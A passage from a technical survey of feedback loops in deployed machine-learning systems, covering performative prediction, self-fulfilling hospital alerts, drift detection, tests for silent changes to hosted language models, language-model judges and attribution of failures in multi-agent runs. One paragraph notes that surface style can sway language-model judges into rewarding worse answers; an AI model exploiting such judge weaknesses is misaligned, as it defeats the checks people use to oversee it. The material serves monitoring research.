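The simplest remedy is a smaller k. With a 12-month delay, the lender can avoid overshoot by removing less than about 2.9% of the error each month, but most of a deviation then remains for well over a year.

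A dead band is a range of measured errors to which the software doesn't respond. If the lender grants 5,000 loans a month and 5% default, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.3 points, so a dead band of ±0.6 points would prevent most corrections to random noise. It would also leave a real error of 0.5 points, or 25 unexpected defaults a month, uncorrected. It wouldn't stop the oscillation in the 25% loop, because the measured error there stays at 4 points, far outside the band, while the overshoot builds up.

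In *Control Strategies for Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, Filieri, Maggio and colleagues recommend that when an action takes time to work, the controller either wait until the effect is measurable or act on a prediction of it. If the lender made one full correction and then waited 13 months, it would avoid the overshoot, but a new deviation that began just after a correction could last about two years.

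Prediction works better here. The software records its own corrections, so if it has already shifted the predictions by 3 points, it can subtract those from the 4 points it measures. Equivalently, the lender can run today's model on last year's applications and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. Retraining a model from scratch on old outcomes does much the same thing, so ordinary retraining needn't oscillate even when labels arrive late. This assumes that people would have repaid at the same rate whatever the model had predicted.

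### When the model changes its own data

That assumption often fails. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the prediction makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Crime forecasts that direct police patrols and traffic forecasts that redirect drivers are other examples.

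Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. Retraining fits the next model to the data produced by the last one:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t),

where Z is a case with its outcome and ℓ is the loss. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

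ε < γ/β.

The three quantities have exact definitions:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured by the average distance one would have to shift the probability to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. If the loss is a steep-sided bowl, a small change in the data moves its lowest point only slightly.
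- Joint smoothness, β, is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as either the parameters or the data change.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if that product is below 1.

In a one-dimensional example, let θ be the predicted default rate for one type of applicant, y be 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and the loss be ½(y − θ)². The slope of this loss with respect to θ is θ − y, which changes by as much as θ or y does, so γ and β are both 1 and retraining converges if ε is below 1. Each retraining sets the next prediction to the last observed default rate.

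| Default rate when the model predicts θ | Successive predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6% + 0.5θ (higher interest causes some defaults) | 6%, 9%, 10.5%, 11.3%, 11.6% | Converges to 12% |
| 6% + 1.2θ (higher interest causes many defaults) | 6%, 13.2%, 21.8%, 32.2%, 44.6% | Runs away until it hits 100% |
| 22% − 1.2θ (the lender helps people it thinks are at risk) | 11%, 8.8%, 11.4%, 8.3%, 12.1% | Swings around 10% more and more widely |

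In the first row, the loop settles at a 12% default rate, twice the 6% that would have defaulted without the extra interest. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes can't detect this increase, because the model also predicts 12%.

A stable model may not have the lowest prediction error. In this example, predicting 0% would give an average squared error of 0.06, compared with about 0.106 at the stable point, because fewer people would default. Retraining can't find the better prediction because each round fits only the data that the previous model produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the best one are close when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is strongly convex.

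They also tried retraining on a public credit-scoring dataset with 18,357 people. In their simulation, applicants could alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky, while their true outcomes stayed the same. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to alter and diverged when they were easy to alter. A variant that updated the model by one small step per round also settled when sensitivity was low, even though it never met its own, stricter condition for convergence. A system that breaks such a condition may therefore still be stable, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that stability is no longer guaranteed.

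One option for systems outside the limit is to retrain on data from several earlier models as well as the latest. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this converges for a broader class of problems. In the third row of the table, training on an equal mix of data from the last two models gives 11%, 8.8%, 10.1%, 10.6%, 9.5% and 9.9%, so the swings die away. In the second row, the same mix only slows the divergence, because old data can't stop a loop in which every prediction pushes the outcome further in the same direction.

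A neural network's loss is usually not convex in its parameters. Applicants also respond to a network's answers, and two networks with very different parameters can give every applicant the same answer. Another reply, *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), therefore treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

The lender wouldn't know ε. To estimate it, the lender would have to deploy different models and see how borrowers reacted, which takes a year per attempt. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it leaves out recessions. If defaults rose after the lender changed its model, it couldn't easily tell whether the new model or a recession had caused the rise.

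### When a successful alert looks like a false alarm

Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and only 20 deteriorate. The model was right about 60 patients, but the records contain 80 apparent false alarms. A monitor would report that the share of correct alerts had dropped from 60% to 20%.

Automatic retraining would then make the model worse. The new model predicts a 20% risk for patients with these symptoms. If the hospital sends alerts only above 50%, the next 100 such patients get no alert and no extra treatment, and 60 of them deteriorate. The next retraining restores the alert, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which any prediction of at least ½ makes the outcome 0 and any lower prediction makes it 1. No stable model exists, and retraining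 alternates between predicting 1 and 0.

The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes research finding that a hospital model's success can worsen its own later performance in this way. Changes in care prompted by one model can also worsen other models, because they are all trained on the same patients' records.

Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) considered a model that wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. If doctors believe the prediction and give only palliative care, the patient may die as a result, and the next training set will then include the death as if the prediction had been right. The researchers simulated this with records of about 31,000 stays at a Boston hospital, changing a patient's label to "died"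 whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor acted on the prediction.

The rate of false predictions of death rose with repeated updates. When labels were clean, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated. When doctors acted on the predictions, creating a feedback loop, the model that was never updated did better.

Two other results matter for designing a monitor or policy engine. In one experiment, the model kept ranking patients about as well as before, so its AUC hardly changed while false positives kept rising. A dashboard that tracked only AUC would not have shown the damage. Retraining on only the past year's data was also one of the worst strategies, although earlier research on the same hospital's data had recommended it as the quickest way to adapt to a new records system. The model has the most influence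 on recent data, even though those data are the most relevant to current conditions.

Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst case. Doctors who relied on their own judgement part of the time slowed the rise in false positives considerably. Retraining without any of the cases that the model had predicted as positive worked almost as well as knowing which labels were wrong. That remedy is less attractive for an alert that prevents harm, because the hospital would discard the records of its recent high-risk patients, which are the cases most needed for training the model.

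### Randomised holdouts

The direct way to learn what would have happened without an intervention is to withhold it from a few people chosen at random. Their outcomes show whether the model's predictions are right, and comparing their outcomes with everyone else's shows whether the intervention works.

Withholding alerts to measure their effect can seriously harm patients. If the hospital flags 1,000 patients a month and withholds the alert from 5%, 50 patients go without it. With the rates above, 30 of them deteriorate instead of 10, so the measurement harms 20 people a month. The estimated deterioration rate without alerts is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 60% ± 14 points. Halving that margin requires withholding the alert from 200 patients, and 80 more of them deteriorate than would have with the alert.

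Withholding the alert is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether it helps, because the holdout then also serves as a trial of the alert. Once there is good evidence that the alert helps, continuing to withhold it knowingly exposes patients to harm for the sake of monitoring. Monedo's random loan approvals distributed harms and benefits differently, because applicants received the loans they had asked for and the lender bore most of the losses, though some borrowers ended up with debts they couldn't repay.

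Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept randomised decisions. If a model gives different answers for two similar patients, doctors may stop trusting it. A hospital could limit the randomisation to patients close to the alert threshold, where doctors might reasonably disagree about treatment, but the results wouldn't show whether the model was still right about the sickest patients. The hospital could also introduce the alert one ward at a time, in random order, so that nobody is excluded permanently. That would provide clean labels only during the rollout, and drift is most likely afterwards.

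Without randomisation, the hospital should at least record whom an alert affected, a need the Michigan account emphasises. Analysts can then exclude or adjust those cases. But doctors choose which alerts to ignore, and the patients they leave untreated probably looked healthier in ways the record doesn't show. Those patients' outcomes would therefore understate the treated patients' risk.

### Control theory for software

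Control engineers have long designed feedback loops that provably settle, for example in factories and aircraft, and software researchers have tried to borrow their methods. In the process Filieri and colleagues describe, the designer chooses a measurable goal, such as a response time, and identifies the settings that software can adjust, such as the number of servers. The designer then models how each setting affects the goal, derives a controller from the model, and proves that the combined system is stable before testing it.

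The modelling step is difficult because workloads vary and parts of the software often respond non-linearly. Filieri, Hoffmann and Maggio (2014) automated this step in *Automated design of self-adaptive software with control-theoretical formal guarantees*. Their method builds an approximate model of the software and a matching controller, then keeps updating the model as conditions change. They applied it to three case studies in different domains, each with requirements other than correct output.

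The delay formula shows how accurate a controller's model needs to be. If software tries to remove a fraction k of an error, but each adjustment has r times the effect that the model predicts, the fraction it actually removes is kr. A server controller with no delay and k = 0.5 stays stable until r reaches 4, so a crude model is good enough. The lender's loop with k = 0.1 becomes unstable when r passes about 1.26, so the swings will grow if borrowers react more than about 26% more strongly to a change than the lender expects.

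Shevtsov, Berekmeri and colleagues make a related criticism of testing and model checking, which assume an accurate model of the software's behaviour even though designers have only partial knowledge of it. Filieri, Hoffmann and Maggio's answer is to update the model continually. This suits a web server, where the effect of adding a machine is visible within minutes. For the risk model, software would need years of deliberate changes to estimate the relationship between a change and its effect, and that relationship might have changed by then.

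Proofs from control theory also hold only if the software can measure the error. Response times are available for every request, but the lender's outcome data is late and incomplete. Researchers can substitute an estimate from holdouts, early signs or reweighted data, but then the proof applies only to the estimate. The controller can then keep the estimated error exactly on target while the true error drifts.

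The last assumption is that the goal stays fixed. A lender may want fewer defaults this year and more customers next year, or a regulator may change the fairness measure. Filieri and colleagues describe two ways to handle conflicting goals: rank them, or combine them in a cost function that sets how much of one is worth giving up for another. Maggio, Papadopoulos and colleagues point out in their 2017 work on software with several goals that an earlier ranked design guaranteed only the top goal. Under that design, a lender that ranked default losses first and fairness second would have no guarantee about fairness.

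### Controllers that interfere with each other

Controllers that are stable on their own can be unstable together. Suppose one program at the lender shifts the predictions and another moves the approval cut-off, both in response to last year's excess defaults. Each removes 8% of the error a month, safely below the limit of 12.6%. Together they remove 16%, so the error swings more and more widely, even though neither team would find a fault by testing its own program.

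The programs can also interfere with each other when their goals conflict. For example, if one program makes the cut-off stricter to reduce defaults, it can widen the gap in approval rates between two groups. If another program then relaxes the cut-off for one group, defaults rise again. Konstantinos Angelopoulos and colleagues (2018) point out that some methods ignore such conflicts by dealing with each goal separately.

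Matsunaga calculated the effect of such interference for two errors with the same delay. In one case, each correction of strength q acts on its own error with strength q·cos φ and spills over onto the other with strength q·sin φ, in opposite directions for the two errors. Both errors die away only if

0 < q < 2cos((dπ + |φ|)/(2d+1)).

At φ = 30°, half of each correction's strength spills over to the other error, and the lender's limit falls from 0.126 to 0.084. At 90°, each correction affects only the wrong error, so the limit is zero and no correction is small enough to settle. Loops that interfere must therefore run more slowly, unless one controller handles both errors and allows for the spillover. This requires an accurate model of how the components affect each other, which is hard to get when they are as entangled as the lender's model and cut-off.

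### A verified fallback

Nobody can prove much about a policy engine that learns from experience. A Simplex architecture lets control engineers use such a component without trusting it completely. The component runs the system while conditions stay within set limits. If conditions move outside those limits, a switch transfers control to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified in advance.

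The limits have to trigger the switch to the fallback before the system is in danger, while the fallback still has time to work. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the switch takes half a second, the vehicle travels another 10 metres before it starts braking, so the switch must begin at least 50 metres from an obstacle.

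A limit on the default rate would take effect a year too late, so the lender would have to limit quantities it can see immediately, such as the approval rate, the cut-off or the total shift in predictions. Suppose the fallback freezes all automatic changes once the predictions have shifted by 5 points in either direction, and prompts staff to investigate. In the 25% loop, the freeze would stop the error at −1 point instead of letting it reach −10.5. Engineers could check this rule completely, because it only adds up past corrections and compares the total with 5.

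The choice of fallback matters as much as the limit. Returning to the lender's last approved model would restore the original 4-point error, and refusing every application would prevent bad loans but also deny loans to everyone who could have repaid. A fixed limit can also block a correction the system needs. If a recession made the predictions 8 points too low, the 5-point limit would leave 3 points uncorrected until someone at the lender raised the limit.

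## Experiments on detecting a deviation and finding its source

### How many cases a detector needs

Before repairing a fault, the lender has to detect it and find its source. In 2018, Rabanser and colleagues measured how many cases it takes to detect a change. They used two public collections of small images, handwritten digits and colour photographs, each with ten classes. They changed the test data and checked whether various detectors raised an alarm at the 5% significance level. In some trials they altered some of the images by adding random noise, rotating or enlarging them, or making tiny edits that fool a classifier. In others they removed images of one class, which is a form of label shift.

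Most detectors condensed each image into a few numbers and ran two-sample tests on them. The best one took the ten class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier and tested each separately, with a correction for running ten tests. With 100 new images, it detected 47% of the shifts. Tests on the raw pixels detected 36%, and a classifier trained to tell new images from old ones detected 21%. The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of detector, as these results for the best detector show.

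| Strength of the shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |

If these rates carried over to the lender, its 330 or so applications a day would usually be enough to detect a large shift, but too few to detect most small ones. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect. They were detected 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% of the time with 10,000. The payslip fault is this kind of shift, because it affects only the customers of one payroll firm.

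Some alarms were correct but useless because the differences they detected were harmless. In one trial, the old data showed objects photographed from one side and the new data showed the same objects from the other. The detector flagged the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The detector also raised an alarm about the original digit collection, whose creators had supposedly divided it at random into training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

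To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues labelled the new images that looked least like the old ones and checked the classifier's accuracy on them. They needed 10 to 100 labels for every 10,000 images. This would suit the document reader, since staff can reread the strangest payslips the same day, but it can't help with the risk model until the loans come due. Accuracy on the strangest cases may also be much lower than accuracy overall, so a team that wants the overall figure still needs a random audit.

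### Estimating accuracy without any labels

Recent experiments on estimating accuracy without labels have had mixed results. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the failures to existing methods taking all their evidence from the model under test, such as its confidence. A data shift that biases the model's predictions therefore biases the evidence too. The paper adds evidence from a large general-purpose model. This should help when the two models make different mistakes, but neither would detect that a recession had changed which borrowers repay their loans.

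*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with a method called POT, which uses the training data's label frequencies as its reference. As the mix of labels the detector assigned began to shift, the estimates from average confidence worsened more than POT's, most of which stayed within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. For the lender's document reader, a 10-point error could hide a drop in accuracy from 95% to 86%.

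POT's reference is also a likely weak point, because the old label frequencies may no longer apply. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists stable label frequencies among the assumptions researchers have used to make such estimates possible. The lender couldn't make that assumption in a recession, when more borrowers default.

Results on artificial shifts don't always carry over to other data. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies models that classify each point in a network using its neighbours, so a shift at one point also affects the points around it. Under an artificial shift, a label-free estimate closely followed the falling accuracy, but on two other datasets it overshot. The obstacle was measuring accuracy, since with a correct figure one simple adjustment would have repaired the model's confidence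 scores on every dataset in the study. The estimate was also unreliable for the music model that Leest and colleagues tested, where it was good for a real change in listening but poor for a broken data join.

### Checking whether a service still runs the same model

Many companies use a language model that another firm runs, and that firm can change the model without telling them. If the lender's chatbot depends on such a service, the lender can't inspect the model, but it can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy or with the service's own answers from last month.

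Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a two-sample test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to both sources and counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token, meaning a word or part of a word. The test statistic is

(average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the service) − 2 × (average matches between them).

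Suppose two answers from the reference match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 12, and an answer from the reference matches one from the service at only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It should be close to zero if both sources run the same model. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times, recomputing the statistic each time, to see how large it gets by chance.

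Gao and colleagues tried the test on models with known changes, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. The changes included watermarking and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save money). The median detection rate was 77%, but the test rarely detected the mildest form of quantization.

In the summer of 2024, the team then audited 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models published by Meta. A service failed only if its answers differed from those of Meta's model at both full and half precision. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The team discloses this connection in the paper and states that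 it shared no results with any provider before publication.

A service can fail this test and still meet the lender's standard. On a set of programming tasks, the size of the statistic explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between services. Passing doesn't prove that a service is faithful either, because *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the audit. The paper applied the test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models and detected differences between the answers of one reseller's "GPT-5" and those of the official model on two sets of questions.

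Each audit in 2024 cost less than a dollar, but checking hundreds of services every hour becomes expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced the prompt to the single letter "x". They recorded the probabilities that the service reported for the first token of its reply and tested whether the averages had changed. To compare methods, they built TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 altered versions of each of five open models. The smallest alteration was a single step of extra training.

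| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |

Here, AUC is the probability that a test scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one. The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of the one-letter test over the algebra questions is its lower price.

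Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 services for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. No provider confirmed a change. Two declined to share details and two didn't reply, so the false-alarm rate on live services is unknown, although the team set a very high threshold of 12 standard deviations. At least one change was probably trivial, because only the text of the tokens changed, not their probabilities.

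Only 23% of the services that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach report token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that works without them. It searches for prompts to which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens. Even a tiny change to the model usually makes one token much more likely than the other, so the service begins to give the same reply every time. The researchers found such prompts for 78% of 131 services. In a separate trial, they checked 53 services daily for 23 days and detected 8 lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

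### Language models as judges

A language model can cheaply assess a changed chatbot's answers to find out whether they have become worse. The usual check on such a judge is how often it agrees with people, but this number is easy to misread. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are bad, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time but catches none of the bad answers. The lender should instead measure both the share of bad answers the judge catches and the share of good ones it rejects.

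Agreement also depends on the share of answers that are bad. A judge that accepts every good answer and half of the bad ones agrees with people on 95% of answers when 10% are bad, but on only 80% when 40% are bad. A high agreement rate before a fault therefore doesn't guarantee a high one afterwards, when the monitor is needed.

The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. It remained unbiased in a simulation where half of the live answers were right but the share of right answers in the audited sample varied from 25% to 75%. In practice, the judge's error rates can change. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) cites earlier findings that surface features of a text can sway language-model judges, so a new version of the chatbot that writes in a different style might get better marks for worse answers.

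### Tracing a fault through the flow of data

If a monitor detects that the lender is refusing more people than usual, the cause could be any component or a change in the applicants. In *Causal fault localisation in dataflow systems*, Paleyes and Lawrence (2023) tested an automatic way to find the cause in systems that record the data passing between components, as a data-oriented architecture does.

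Their method needs a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Researchers usually have to draw one from expert knowledge or infer it from data, and they can miss an arrow. *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs* (2023) had proposed using the program's own map of which component feeds which. Since the program defines that map, it is complete by design. Write xᵢ for the output of component i. The probability of everything in the system is then a product with one factor for each component or outside input:

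P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | inputs to i).

A bug in one component changes that component's factor. Later components receive different data, but their factors stay the same. The method works backwards from the final output, testing at each component whether the relation between input and output has changed. It also scores how much each data stream contributed to the change in the final output.

The scores are Shapley values, which divide a total among several contributors. Suppose an update introduces a bug into the lender's reader in the same month that the mix of applicants changes, and the average predicted risk rises from 10% to 15%. Statistical models of the old and new parts suggest that the bug alone would have raised it to 13% and the new mix alone to 11%. The bug adds 3 points with the old applicants and 4 with the new ones, so its score is the average, 3.5. The new mix adds 1 point with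 the old reader and 2 with the faulty one, so its score is 1.5. The two scores add up to the rise of 5 points.

Paleyes and Lawrence ran five experiments on three existing dataflow systems:

- In a program that processes car insurance claims, they made one component classify every low-value claim as simple.
- In the same program, they raised the amounts that customers claimed by 50%.
- In an earthquake dashboard, they slowed one component by half a second to a second.
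- In a program that analyses DNA, they changed each of two inputs in turn, which made two experiments.

Each of the five experiments ran 20 times, and the altered component or input got the highest average score in every one. In one run of the first experiment, the method gave a probability of 50% to the output of the faulty component and 25% to the next candidate, so an engineer would have known where to look first.

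These were fairly easy cases. Each had a single fault, the researchers assumed that a monitor had already detected it, and no graph had more than 20 nodes. They also didn't compare the method with a simpler one, such as looking for the earliest stream that changed. Paleyes and Lawrence don't consider the technique ready for production. It can't handle graphs with loops, which is a serious limitation for a system whose outputs affect its own later adjustments.

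The payslip fault would also be harder than any of the five. Only the incoming documents have changed, not the reader's code, so in principle the reader's relation between input and output is the same as before. The method should therefore attribute the deviation to the documents, as it would after a real pay cut, and staff would still have to compare the payslips by payroll firm.

### Naming the agent and the step at fault

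A team of language-model agents can work through each task differently, so there may be no fixed map of its data flow. Researchers usually give the log of a failed run to another language model and ask it which agent made the mistake that caused the failure, and at which step.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a test of finding the source of a failure, called Who&When. It contains 184 failed attempts by AI agents to answer real-world questions. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), software had assembled the agents in 126 of these runs, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, a five-agent team designed by people. Three experts spent 84 hours identifying the decisive error in each run, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers and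 settled those by discussion. A judge's accuracy on this test therefore measures how often it agrees with the experts' consensus.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read either the whole log at once or one step at a time. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) later tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with and without a graph of how parts of the run influenced each other. The table gives accuracy when the judge wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

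| Judge | Agent, assembled by software | Step, assembled by software | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5, step by step | 54% | 42% | 59% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5, influence graph | 71% | 55% | 64% | 29% |

In 2025, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing at naming the step at fault in runs by the software-assembled teams. Its accuracy on Magentic-One fell to almost zero in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. By August 2026, a newer model using the same simple method was right more than twice as often. The influence graph improved accuracy further, and all four models compared reached between 53% and 55% step accuracy with it on the shorter runs. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* achieved a higher accuracy,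 72%, at naming the agent at fault in Magentic-One.

Even so, the best methods identify the wrong agent in almost three in ten failures. A system that automatically rewrote the instructions of whichever agent the judge named would regularly alter one that was working. Attribution is more reliable when results are combined over many failures. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried had poor accuracy on single runs, but each identified the Magentic-One agent that was most often at fault, which may be all a developer needs to decide which component to improve.

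An approximate location can also save time, but accuracy figures can make it look more useful than it is. *DeFA* (2026) reports that judging step by step came within three steps of the decisive error in about 60% of the Who&When runs. Two-thirds of those runs have at most ten steps, so a window of three steps on either side covers much of a typical log.

A system could also act only on diagnoses that its judge reports with high confidence. *VERSE* (2026), a system that revises the software around an AI agent, collected 889 diagnoses of runs that each had one deliberately inserted fault. Its judge reported a confidence above 0.85 in 45% of cases and was right in 95% of those. If that held in practice, a policy engine could handle 45 of every 100 failures alone, with about two misdiagnosed, and refer the other 55 to staff. The judge identified the type of failure much more reliably than its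 location. VERSE therefore gives its optimizer, which writes repairs, tools for testing a diagnosis before it submits a repair, but the optimizer decides whether to use them.

### How artificial faults differ from real ones

Labeling natural failures takes people hours, so newer benchmarks use inserted faults. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by adding one error to a successful run. The true cause of each failure is therefore known, but the insertion can leave traces. In one part of the benchmark, the agent's written reasoning always stops after the inserted error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* found that choosing the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because judges already score nearly full marks on them, and it is unclear how much of that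 success depends on such traces.

Who&When Pro also keeps only the errors that turned a success into a failure. In the VERSE experiments, 36% of inserted faults did so, but only 7% of those in the information given to the agent. Faults that usually do no harm are therefore rare in such a benchmark, though they may be common in practice. A misread payslip, for example, changes the decision only for an applicant near the lender's cut-off.

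The choice of fault generator could also affect how well a detector performs, even when the bugs are in the same code. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) inserted bugs into OpenStack, a large cloud-computing system. In the same 20 functions of one component, bugs from a traditional rule-based tool caused one catastrophic failure, while bugs from two language models caused six and five.

#### Several causes at once

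Real failures often have more than one cause. *CatchBench* (2026) mentions a collection of 148 agent runs in which people marked 841 errors, nearly six per run. Who&When handles this by attributing each failure to the earliest decisive error, assuming that every later step would go right without it. But if the lender's reader misses an applicant's overtime and a separate mistake has made the cut-off too strict, correcting the reader alone might still leave the applicant without a loan.

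Some failures aren't caused by an agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 natural failures and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused them. A judge that must always name an agent would have been wrong about all 12. *POIROT* (2026) uses a more realistic set-up, a simulated medical team in which any combination of seven components, including hardware and people, can be at fault. That makes 128 possible answers, compared with seven if only one component could fail.

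#### Gradual change

Most of these experiments also introduce the fault all at once. For instance, Rabanser and colleagues compared a clean set of images with an altered one. Some detectors would miss the same change if it happened slowly. The one-letter test compares the latest 24 hourly replies with the 24 before them, so a model that changed a little each day for months might never trigger it.

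The lender would have the same problem if it audited 500 payslips a month and compared each month with the last. Suppose the reader's error rate climbs by half a percentage point a month, from 5% to 10%. The standard error of each monthly comparison is at least 1.4 points, so the monthly rise would not stand out. The total rise of 5 points from the original audit is about three standard errors. A fixed reference is therefore better for catching slow faults, as long as somebody updates it after legitimate changes.

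#### Late labels

Experiments on failure attribution begin with a run already known to have failed. *CatchBench* notes that Who&When Pro doesn't test whether a judge could warn of a failure during the run while keeping false alarms within a limit. The lender is in a worse position because it doesn't know for a year which approvals were mistakes.

Using only the labels that have already arrived is risky. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) notes that leaving out cases with missing labels generally biases the result, unless the labels are missing completely at random. Loan outcomes don't meet that condition. Three months after a change to the risk model, the only final outcomes might be early defaults, because the borrowers who will repay are still repaying. A monitor that ignored the unfinished loans would then report a default rate of 100%.

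## Experiments on automatic correction

### When to retrain

Many teams retrain their models on a fixed schedule, such as every night or every month. They can instead retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm, or when they expect the improvement to be worth the cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, made the last option precise. The total cost of a retraining schedule over T periods is

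α × (number of retrainings) + E₁ + E₂ + … + E_T,

where E₁ is the error rate in the first period and so on, and α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. With the lender's costs from the earlier example (£20,000 per retraining and £500 per mistake), α is 20,000/5,000,000 = 0.004, which matches the 0.4-point improvement needed to break even within a month. If the new model stayed better for a year, an average improvement of about 0.03 points would be enough.

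Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit for the cheapest schedule:

number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α/L),

where L is the most that one extra period of newer training data can change a model's error rate. If L is 0.1 percentage points, the lender should retrain at most 10 times a year. This limit is loose, because skipping one monthly retraining saves the equivalent of 0.4 points and adds at most 0.1 points of error to that month. If every retraining needed £1 million of checks, the formula would give a negative number, so the lender shouldn't retrain at all that year.

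Regol and colleagues forecast the future error rates in the sum. Their program fits a simple regression to the error rates of earlier models on later batches of data, using each model's age and the size of the data shift. It then predicts the error rates of models not yet trained. At each step, it compares pessimistic estimates (the 95th percentile) of the total cost with and without retraining, and chooses the option with the lower estimate.

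The table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales will rise or fall. CARA is an older cost-aware method that Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) proposed in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*.

| Policy | Retrainings when cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost | Retrainings when expensive (α = 0.9) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN drift detector | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
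| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Forecasting program | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The drift detector retrained equally often in both cases because it has no information about cost. Over a range of costs, the forecasting program did best on six of seven datasets, and CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. Several of the margins were tiny, but on the largest task, identifying animals in photographs, the program's combined score was 3.05, against 3.74 for the next best method (lower is better). The experiments gave the program up-to-date error rates, whereas the lender's error rates would be a year old.

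#### Schedules against alarms

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) found that retraining on a fixed schedule often works better than retraining in response to a drift detector. Each policy could retrain a model 5, 10 or 20 times per data stream, and the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed halfway through. After a sudden change in synthetic data, models retrained on a fixed schedule were right 70% of the time, compared with about 62% for models retrained when the recent error rate passed a threshold and 61% for those retrained after ADWIN alarms. On data from LendingClub, a US lending company, the same three policies were right 70%, 67% and 69% of the time across all types of change, while a model that was never retrained was right 49% of the time.

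The error threshold failed because it responded to noise and used at least two-thirds of its retrainings before the change, when they did no good. ADWIN was not sensitive enough and used only 30% of its allowed retrainings when the change was gradual. The two alarm-based policies came out slightly ahead only when conditions kept switching back and forth, and that advantage could have been due to chance.

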